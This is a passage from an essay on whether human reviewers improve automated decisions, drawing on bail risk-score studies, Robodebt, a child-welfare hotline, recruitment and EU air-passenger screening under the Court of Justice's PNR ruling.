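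Like Hinsch after him, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that people cannot judge a case without generalising. For example, an official who distrusts a nervous claimant relies on a poor generalisation about how liars behave. There is also some evidence that experts are less flexible than they seem. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites research in several high-stakes settings showing that compact decision rules can approximate experts' decisions well.

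Schauer's reply rules out individual justice in the literal sense, because nobody can assess a case without drawing on other cases. It is still possible in a more modest sense, because a reviewer can consider a fact that nobody thought to list in advance and look for evidence that this person's own conduct produced. Geddes gives a reason to care about such evidence even when it is no more accurate. When a ride-sharing car injures a pedestrian, the evidence might be an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time and says it was an Uber, or only the fact that Uber runs 80% of such cars in the area. The probability is the same, but if market share were enough for liability, Uber would pay for its competitors' accidents and they would have less reason to drive safely.

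Huq concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies a general right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that a machine's decision is insufficiently reasoned or individual, and harm to others. On accuracy, he mentions Flint, Michigan, which gave up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes because of community pressure and went back to human choices that found far fewer. He thinks a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court, would usually better address concerns about due process, privacy and discrimination.

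Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* makes the same argument and warns that individual appeals can add errors as well as remove them. Robodebt partly supports this. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS complied with the tribunal's decisions in those cases but otherwise kept averaging. Because the method itself was at fault, the remedy had to reach everyone affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, and also that the rules and algorithms be made available for independent experts to examine.

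But good calibration would not have helped Ruth. A score of 0.25 is well calibrated if 25 of every 100 people who receive it have been overpaid, and the other 75 owe nothing. That may justify checking all 100, but it can't justify billing all of them. Before the city bills a household, someone has to establish what that household earned. Huq's argument leaves open whether a human has to do this.

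### When the model reads the whole file

The models in Ruth's city and in France use coded fields. Current language models can process an entire case file, including letters and interview transcripts. They can compare what a claimant said with her bank statements, and detect that a payment labelled as wages was compensation for an injury. The reviewer's easiest advantage used to be access to material outside the coded fields, such as a letter about the claimant's son's job, but that letter is now part of the data behind the score.

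A reviewer who reads the same file the model used has no additional information. The human judges in Grove and Meehl's studies seldom beat a simple formula, even when they had more information than it used, so an agency has little reason to expect a second reading to improve the result. If the reviewer sees only the model's summary, they have less information than the model used.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* says that we will prize human discretion if we think algorithms cannot capture the factors that matter in individual cases. This common argument is getting weaker, because models that read everything in the file can increasingly capture those factors. The paper adds that people may also prefer human decisions because they consider them morally superior or more legitimate. That reason still applies when a model reads the whole file, but it does not show that a human decision will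 be more accurate.

A reviewer can still add facts from outside the file. Even a careful reading of Amato's annual total and the letters to her old address could not show what she had earned each fortnight, so Centrelink had to ask her employer and her bank. In principle, an AI agent could send the same requests if the agency authorised it, so even this advantage is not unique to humans. For now, though, a home visit or a conversation may bring out things that a claimant would never write down.

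Models that read letters can also reproduce caseworkers' old habits, as Amsterdam's model did, by learning from past cases which explanations caseworkers found suspicious. When a model predicts future conduct, even the most complete file contains no record of what the person will do.

Finding the decisive fact helps little if the reviewer cannot act on it. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes automated decisions in Australia that neither departmental reviewers nor the Administrative Review Tribunal can replace with their own. They can only order another assessment, after which the system generates a new decision. Reassessment may help if it records something the first assessment missed. But if the system cannot take the decisive fact into account, it will produce the same result each time.

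## What reviewers do when they are shown a score

Even a reviewer who has the decisive fact and the power to act on it may let the score stand. It is hard to tell how often this happens from an agency's override rate, because a reviewer who rarely overrides a system may be deferring to it or may simply agree with it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to find out what the same reviewers decide when they can't see the score.

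Most research on how reviewers respond to a score has studied bail in the United States. Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial and whether to demand money as a condition. Courts then record whether the defendant returned to court and was arrested again, so researchers can check the decisions against an outcome. But the judge has to make a forecast, whereas a benefit investigator can look up a wage. Until recently, the field evidence came mainly from bail and sentencing courts and one child-welfare hotline, and much of the data dates from 2015 to 2020. Studies published in 2026 add evidence on admissions officers and recruiters, and a larger bail trial.

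### How often reviewers override

Dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss court or commit a new offence. A locally chosen formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge would see the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early paper on the trial, describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a similar trial with 9,855 first arrests in four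 Utah counties, where judges decided from the file without a hearing.

| Share of all cases | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Judge saw the recommendation and was harsher | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Judge saw the recommendation and was more lenient | 17.1% | 5.6% |
| All departures from a visible recommendation | 24.5% | 51.7% |
| All differences from a hidden recommendation | 30.1% | 57.7% |

In both places, showing judges the recommendation moved a net 6 or so decisions in 100 towards it. The judges would have reached most of the matching decisions anyway. If an agency reported only the Wisconsin override rate of 24.5%, readers might think the judge followed the score in the other three quarters of cases, but the judge agreed with it in 70% of cases without having seen it.

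Both trials used the same score, but the recommendation was usually stricter than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges in Utah. Part of this difference reflects the local formulas, and part may reflect a different view of how much risk justifies bail. A judge who wants to require money bail from anyone with more than a small risk will repeatedly override a lenient formula without disagreeing about how risky any defendant is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also notes that one judge handled all the cases in the original Wisconsin study, so those figures describe only that judge's decisions.

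Override rates can differ just as much within one court. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used its own score. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one. The overall override rate was low, at 18%, mainly because the system recommended detention in only 16% of cases.

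Recommendations seem to have more influence in borderline cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which Kentucky bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that adding recommendations changed these judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. A judge may therefore react differently to "moderate risk" and to "moderate risk, release recommended", although the second phrase adds no information about the defendant.

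Scores had less influence on admissions officers at a selective American university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models that predicted about equally well whom the university would admit. They trained one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. The two scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

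Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing reviewers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 points. Because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, the experiment can't rule out that the higher score improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce a consistently larger effect.

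Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score. The experiment suggests that this was because officers and models mostly valued the same things in an application, not because the officers were following the models. It did not measure overrides in the strict sense, because the university used the scores to help officers decide where to direct their attention and never as a threshold. The officers also had recommendation letters that the models did not. Since every applicant's score was displayed, the experiment can't show what the officers would have done without one.

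### Whether the overrides are right

Counting overrides is easier than judging whether they were right, because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Comparing judges with the system is also unfair if one releases more people than the other, because the stricter of the two will have fewer new arrests even if it is no better at predicting which defendants would be rearrested.

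Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. The algorithm would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices led to two more failures than the algorithm's would have, and strictness cannot explain the difference.

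To estimate the figure of 12, the researchers needed to know how defendants would have behaved if this judge had followed the algorithm and released them instead of detaining them. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so similar defendants came before other judges, some of whom released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers extrapolated from the outcomes of those releases.

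On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by overriding at random. The other 10%, about six of the court's 62 judges, did better in both accuracy and fairness, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them.

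This mostly agrees with an earlier laboratory study by Green and Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*. People who saw a risk score made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but their predictions were still significantly less accurate than the score. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from hiring, where managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees.

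In Wisconsin, however, the judge appeared to decide more accurately than the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as a false positive if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it, and release without payment as a false negative if the person then got into trouble. Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the recommendation in every case would have produced more false positives than the judge's decisions did, and more errors overall in predicting missed court dates and violent offences.

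The two results conflict less than they seem to. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge and the score, each at its own level of strictness. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 37% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25% when deciding alone. Only 5% of the defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence, so almost any increase in strictness adds more false positives than it prevents false negatives. The judge may have been better at telling higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones, but could also have done better just by imposing cash bail less often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model as a replacement for the judge and found that it did worse, but that test was in 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

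The Utah figures allow a rougher check. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing and whose judge saw the recommendation, 14.8% of those given cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 11.8% of those released without it. Where the PSA recommended against simple release, the figures were 23.9% and 15.9%. Within each recommendation, judges therefore seem to have set cash bail for the riskier defendants. But Imai and colleagues warn against using such raw figures to measure whether decisions were correct. A defendant who can't pay and stays in jail has less opportunity to offend, and losing a job while there may make offending more likely later.

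They also question what a correct override would be. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does not intervene, but a high score is commonly treated as a reason to intervene. Cash bail might prevent one defendant's arrest, make no difference for another who would offend either way, and cause the arrest of a third. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without bail, and bail would cut that chance to 10% for the first but not change it for the second. A judge who demands bail only from the first overrides the score for the second, and may well be right even if the second is later arrested.

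#### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a rare test of whether reviewers notice mistakes. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has helped them by using government records to estimate the risk to the children and displaying a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

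For a time, database queries wrongly returned zero for some of the model's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen. Their data covers 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the model. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

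The workers often compensated for scores that were too low. Of the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others with similar displayed scores. This suggests the workers were recognising families who needed help, and had not just become more cautious.

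They were less successful with scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate an overestimated case only in the highest range. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so most of the mistaken labels still led to an investigation. Some of those families will have had correct scores just below the cut-off and good reasons for a visit. For someone in Ruth's position, the result for overestimated scores is the more relevant one.

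De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could hear the caller's account and open the underlying records. When the model counted a family's past contact with child services as zero, the worker could see the actual history. The workers had also learned to assess calls before the model existed, and the authors wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The study was retrospective, so it cannot separate these influences.

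The errors in Allegheny County resemble the mistyped benefit amount in Ruth's file, so the workers' success does not show that they could have identified a family whose score was correctly calculated but misleading. Reviewers also sometimes miss the worst errors. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

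### What the better judges used

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city all received the same kind of report, with the score, the facts behind it, and some information that the algorithm ignored: a detailed description of the charges and the defendant's address, telephone number, race and gender. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had also noted an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to a victim. The judges usually decided from this report before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes, so the additional information they had was mostly a few lines on a form.

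Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges made good use of information outside the data behind the original score. They trained a new model to predict the judges' release decisions from those data alone. The better judges made more accurate decisions than the model imitating them, so something outside the data must have helped. The weaker judges were less accurate than the model imitating them, so whatever they added to the recorded facts made their decisions worse, much as in the older studies of clinical prediction.

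Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe some differences between the better and weaker judges. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating factors or with violent charges involving an adult victim. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although this was a poor predictor of whether they would return to court. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar experience and politics, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

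The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while awaiting trial, they became much more likely to detain people with low scores. This did not detectably reduce misconduct among those they released.

Prediction may not explain all of the better judges' success. They more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or counselling to a release. If the treatment worked, it would have reduced misconduct even if they had released the same people as other judges. The evidence on what they knew also comes partly from their own accounts of what they consider important. Still, all the judges had access to largely the same extra facts, and only about one in ten used them well enough to beat a fairly simple score.

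### Which groups the overrides favour

Reviewers may follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person's group, which is called selective adherence. A benefit official might accept a foreign claimant's high score without much thought but look for an innocent explanation when a claimant from the official's own background gets the same score. Even if the scores show no disparity between groups, reviewers can create one by clearing one group more often than another.

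Lee and colleagues summarise research by Albright on a Kentucky bail reform that made recommendations based on risk scores the default. Judges overrode the default to impose harsher terms more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the gap arose because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants and because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. The difference between counties could have widened the statewide gap even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike.

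Judges in Virginia also departed from risk scores along racial lines when sentencing, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from a study by Stevenson and Doleac. Black offenders received longer sentences than the scores alone would explain. But the judges were more lenient towards young offenders than their high scores suggested. Age is a good predictor of reoffending, so these overrides may have made the predictions worse. Many people consider youth a reason for mercy, however, so the overrides may reflect a defensible view of punishment rather than a mistake or prejudice.

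On the Allegheny County hotline, human judgement seems to have narrowed racial gaps. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis by Cheng and colleagues, who found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with 9% after the workers' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues instead compared investigations before and after the county introduced the model. Investigations became slightly less common for Black children and slightly more common for white children, and the workers' willingness to follow the mandatory label did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

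Recruiters in Denmark also made a system's selections more balanced. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examined 58,765 vacancies that the job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a model listed 100 candidates from a large database of CVs. Recruiters could look at the list or ignore it, and then search for other candidates themselves.

Kaya and Bogers measured how likely a woman in the database was to be selected compared with a man. If recruiters had contacted the model's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. The ratio was 0.79 for the recruiters' own picks from the list and 0.88 for the people they found by searching afterwards. For both groups combined, it was 0.85. When recruiters ignored the list and only searched, the ratio was 0.81.

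The comparison does not establish that seeing a biased list made recruiters search more fairly. Recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy, so the vacancies where they used it may differ in other ways from those where they did not. The ratio also compares women and men in the whole database, not just those qualified for each job, so some of the imbalance could reflect the occupations that women and men work in. Occupation does not explain all of it, since women were underrepresented among the people contacted in 74 of 87 job categories even when compared only with men in the same category.

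*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a parole experiment that is less informative than its results suggest. Forty-eight American volunteers without special expertise decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. They made some decisions alone, some with simulated AI advice, and some with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers balanced the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending.

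For each volunteer, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference between the shares of Black and white candidates who were denied parole, regardless of which group was denied more often. The average gap was 27 percentage points without advice, 19 with it, and 14 with the chart. The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced bias. However, the volunteers made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. The researchers say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but someone who tossed a fair coin for every candidate would show average gaps of about 27, 20 and 14 points, almost exactly the gaps observed. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions.

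Whether human reviewers reduced discrimination or added to it depended on the place and the people, so these studies do not support a general claim either way. The Kentucky and Allegheny County results point in opposite directions, although both come from experienced professionals who were free to depart from a score.

### Why reviewers follow a score or depart from it

Selective adherence explains why a reviewer treats the same score differently for different people. Other mechanisms can make a reviewer follow a score too readily regardless of the person, and these need different remedies.

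De-Arteaga and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. An investigator makes the first kind of error by overlooking an obvious overpayment in an unflagged file, and the second by billing Ruth even though her son's wage record is in the file. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are.

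In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Judges often override the scores, which in Virginia lost influence over time. This is evidence against blanket deference, but frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias. A judge who rejects half of all recommendations might still accept one that the file plainly contradicts. To detect that, researchers need cases where they know the recommendation was wrong and the reviewer had evidence of it, as in Allegheny County.

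Courtroom results may also understate the problem elsewhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns tasks with an answer people could in principle find, such as detecting a fault in an aircraft. Algorithm aversion has mostly appeared in forecasts of what people will do. Checking whether Ruth was overpaid is closer to finding a fault than to predicting a crime, so benefit investigators could be more prone to automation bias than judges are.

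More accurate systems might make human review worse, because reviewers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to pay attention. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI. With a higher-quality one, they performed worse than inexperienced recruiters, apparently because they had stopped making an effort.

A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require, without their noticing and without changing their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the AI but received no recommendation.

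The researchers measured each person's standard of evidence with a formula from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true from false cases from the willingness to say yes:

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of true themes that the person accepts, *F* is the share of false ones, and *Z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person with a lower *c* accepts themes on weaker evidence. The value of *c* was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation than for people who had no help, and 0.34 lower for those who also saw an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from people who had no help.

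For example, suppose an investigator confirms 40% of real overpayments and wrongly confirms 2% of innocent cases. If *c* falls by 0.34 and the investigator's ability to tell the cases apart stays the same, the figures become 53% and 4%. The investigator finds more overpayments but wrongly accuses twice as many innocent people. Overall accuracy might hardly change, so an agency that monitored only the error rate could miss the shift.

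Knowing more about the task made participants better at telling themes apart, but did not stop their standard of evidence from shifting. They were lay people solving word puzzles, and their mistakes harmed nobody, so the size of the effect in a benefit office is uncertain. Explanations accompanied the largest shift, which is still a concern because current models can produce fluent reasons for almost any recommendation. The explanations in this experiment came from GPT-4, a much older model.

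#### Time and the cost of disagreeing

Time pressure, like automation bias, can lead reviewers to accept a score, but for a different reason. A reviewer may doubt the score and know which document would settle the matter, but have another 30 files to finish that day. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on automated advice, and they list time to inspect the records as one of the hotline workers' advantages. People in the word-puzzle experiment took 29 seconds per decision when given only a recommendation and 49 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. An agency that set its targets by the faster figure would leave its reviewers little time to explore the evidence.

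None of the field studies varied how much time reviewers had, so they can't show how many more errors reviewers would catch with more time. The admissions officers were under growing pressure as applications increased, yet the choice of score hardly affected their decisions. A lack of time therefore does not always lead people to follow a score. Reviewers who are short of time may instead rely on their own habits, such as the weaker judges' distrust of defendants from another state.

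A reviewer may also be convinced that the score is wrong and follow it anyway, because disagreeing takes extra effort, even if only a form or a conversation with a supervisor. Before the model existed, workers in Allegheny County investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%. The higher score itself and the need for approval may each explain part of the increase, but the study couldn't separate them. Workers still declined to investigate a third of the calls that carried the label, so the requirement did not stop them from disagreeing.

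Blame is a less visible influence on reviewers. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, it helps to be able to say that the system recommended release. In Albright's interpretation of the Kentucky results, a lenient recommendation reduces the blame a judge would face for a mistaken release, and so leads to more releases in marginal cases, even if judges have not changed their minds about the risk. The same concern can work against the defendant when the system recommends detention, because a judge who overrides it will have to answer for what happens next.

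Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges standing for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. The extra detentions made little difference to how often defendants missed court or were rearrested.

Unelected officials in a benefit office may face a similar imbalance. If an official clears a flagged claimant who later turns out to owe thousands, the file will show who overrode the system. But if the official lets a mistaken flag stand, no one will question the decision until the claimant discovers the error and complains.

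## How human review reduces false positives in the screening of air passengers

An air passenger whom a screening system wrongly flags may never find out, whereas a claimant whom an official wrongly bills can complain once the bill arrives. In Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023), the legal scholars Thönnes and Vavoula point out that neither the EU law on passenger screening nor most of the national laws implementing it expressly require the authorities to tell people about a confirmed match. Mistakes therefore come to light mainly when the officials reviewing matches notice them.

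### From a booking to the police

A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's file on a booking. Depending on what the passenger has told the airline, it can contain the route, travel dates, contact and payment details, seat and baggage. Under the PNR Directive, which the EU adopted in 2016, airlines send the records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a national office called the Passenger Information Unit in the country where the flight lands or takes off. Member states may extend the system to flights within the EU. Denmark does not take part. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which accompanies its review of the directive, says that the records arrive 24 to 48 hours before departure and that the information in them is unverified.

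The unit's software compares the records with databases, including national watch lists, Interpol's list of stolen and lost travel documents, and the Schengen Information System, through which European authorities share alerts about people and objects. To find offenders the police do not yet know, it also checks the records against preset criteria, which describe behaviour that investigators associate with a crime. Examples include paying cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug traffickers often use, or carrying luggage that does not suit the destination or the length of the stay.

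When the software reports a match, a member of the unit's staff has to examine it and either confirm or discard it. The unit sends confirmed matches to the police, to customs or, in many countries, to an intelligence service. Officers there decide whether to question, search or arrest the passenger. They must not base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on the automated result.

### How many matches reviewers discard

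The Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains challenged its country's version of the system, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions about the directive to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. The ruling in case C-817/19, *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), states that staff found at least five in six of the people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 to be wrong matches. The judges took this figure from the European Commission, whose working document gives the share of passengers at each step.

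| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers whom the software matched | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers whom the unit passed on to the authorities | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of matches that the unit did not pass on | 84% | 81% |

"At least five in six" slightly overstates the result for 2019, when reviewers stopped about four in five matches. Out of every million passengers that year, the software picked out 5,900 and the units passed on 1,100. The other 4,800 avoided further attention from the police because a person had checked the match. The reviewers were clearly not approving whatever the software produced, and no group of bail judges in the American studies overrode a system nearly as often.

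A match that a unit passes on may still be wrong. The reviewer has found a reason for the police to look more closely, but only a search or an investigation can establish whether the passenger has done anything wrong. The European Commission reports that authorities in some countries gave the units little feedback on the results, citing confidentiality, data protection and ongoing investigations. One country's authorities believed they had no legal basis for reporting back on individual cases. The published percentages therefore don't show how many of the 1,100 were offenders, or how many of the 4,800 discarded matches concerned offenders whom the reviewers failed to recognise.

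The share of passengers whom reviewers passed on more than doubled between 2018 and 2019. Better criteria or less demanding reviewers could explain the increase, but determining which would require data on the outcomes.

### A million travellers

Suppose 1,000,000 travellers include 100 offenders. The software catches 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. A reviewer then examines each match, confirms 90% of the flagged offenders and clears 95% of the flagged innocent people.

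| | Offenders | Innocent people | Share who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the software | 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Passed on after review | 81 | about 250 | 24% |

The review spares about 4,750 innocent people and makes the selection almost 14 times as precise. Even so, about three in four of the people reported to the police are innocent.

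The reviewer in this example is as accurate as the document check that raised precision from 20% to 82% among 1,000 benefit claimants. Here precision rises to only 24%, because about one in 57 flagged travellers is an offender, whereas one in five of the claimants had broken the rule. To reach 50% precision, the reviewer would have to clear more than 98% of the innocent travellers without clearing any more of the offenders.

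This reviewer discards over 93% of all matches, more than the real units did in either year. A reviewer can therefore discard a high proportion of matches and still leave a list made up mostly of innocent people.

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody knows how many offenders are among real air passengers. But the software in the example flags about 0.5% of travellers, close to the actual 0.59% in 2019, and any search for very rare offenders has the same problem. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, contains a similar calculation. In a population of one million with 100 terrorists, a system with an error rate of 1% correctly flags 99 terrorists and wrongly flags 9,999 other people. Someone who hears that the system is 99% accurate may commit the base-rate fallacy by concluding that a flagged person is 99% likely to be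 a terrorist, when the true figure is about 1%.

#### What the review does not reach

The software does not flag ten of the 100 offenders, so the reviewer never sees them and cannot stop them from boarding. The reviewer clears another nine by mistake, so the whole process misses 19.

The unit could make the software more sensitive, but the reviewers would then have far more innocent people to clear. If the software caught 95 offenders but wrongly flagged 2% of everyone else, it would flag about 20,000 innocent travellers. The same reviewers would pass on four or five more offenders than before and 750 more innocent people.

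Even with human review, the system processes the data of all 1,000,000 travellers. The Court of Justice of the European Union called this "continuous, untargeted and systematic" surveillance and a serious interference with the rights to privacy and data protection. It still allowed the system for flights into and out of the EU, reasoning that offenders could avoid it if it left out certain groups of people or places of departure. The review itself adds to the intrusion for the 4,750 innocent travellers in the example whom the reviewer clears, because an official has studied their travel records. Clearing them also does not show whether the software selects some groups more often than others.

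A reviewer's decision can also affect how long the authorities keep a passenger's data. The directive let them store everyone's records for five years. According to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), they may now keep a passenger's records beyond six months only if there is objective evidence of a risk, and a match that a reviewer has confirmed can count as such evidence. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a match, an innocent passenger's records may therefore stay in the database for years.

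### A name or a pattern of behaviour

How much a reviewer can find out depends heavily on what produced the match. Suppose the software matches a passenger named Anna Novak because a woman of the same name is wanted for drug trafficking. The reviewer compares dates of birth and passport numbers, sees that they belong to different people and discards the match. The European Commission uses this kind of name confusion as its example of a false positive. If the booking contains no passport number, the reviewer may have to wait until the airline collects it at check-in, but the passport can then show whether the two women are the same person.

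Such a document proves only whether Anna is the person in the database. If she is, the alert might still be outdated or unfounded. The Court requires these databases to include people on objective and non-discriminatory grounds. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, doubts that any police database meets this standard (*Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, 2022).

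Suppose the software flags another passenger, Tomas, who bought a ticket the day before departure, paid in cash, and is flying with one small bag on a route that traffickers use. The reviewer can confirm these details and his identity, but that does not show whether he is carrying drugs. He may be travelling to a funeral, but his booking would not mention it, and the unit is unlikely to phone him and ask.

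The reviewer can still look for more information, such as earlier trips. In one case that national authorities gave the European Commission, the criteria suggested that a passenger might be heading for a terrorist training camp. The travel history showed many earlier visits to the same place and attempts to conceal the destination, and the authorities later confirmed the passenger's involvement in a violent extremist organisation. In another case, criteria based on the arrests of earlier smugglers led officers to a previously unknown passenger with 4 kg of heroin. The heroin confirmed the suspicion, but a reviewer could not have found it in the booking.

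The authorities chose these cases to illustrate the system's value, so the cases don't show how often it succeeds. They do suggest that a reviewer may find that travel history strengthens or weakens the suspicion raised by a behavioural match, but that proof often requires a search. The review is supposed to spare innocent travellers that search.

The figures for 2018 and 2019 combine both kinds of match. If most of the discarded matches were mistaken identities, the reviewers may have been very good at comparing passports but much worse at judging people like Tomas.

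### Why the Court relied on reviewers

Under EU law, a measure that restricts a fundamental right must be suitable, meaning that it can contribute to its aim. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that automated analysis of air passengers' unverified data, using models fixed in advance, will always make some errors. It held that the large number of false positives and the possibility of false negatives limited the screening system's suitability but did not remove it, because the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. Given those errors, however, the system's suitability "essentially depends" on whether the manual check works properly.

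The Court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that staff in the same unit treat similar matches alike. The unit must set objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may really be involved in terrorism or in serious crime with a link to air travel. Its staff must also look for discriminatory results and keep records of their reviews, so that others can check whether they acted lawfully.

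After the review, the unit may pass a match on only if it finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. It must hold the match back if staff have reason to believe the processing led to a discriminatory result. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the police must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.

To protect human review, the judges also prohibited self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. If nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the reviewer can't check the reasons and the passenger can't challenge them. The criteria must also consider both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. This should prevent some false matches, although an exonerating fact that the software has already considered doesn't help the reviewer.

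Passengers must be able to understand the workings of the criteria, the programs and the review well enough to decide whether to go to court, but the authorities need not show them the criteria at that stage. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at risk.

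### Whether the review can bear that weight

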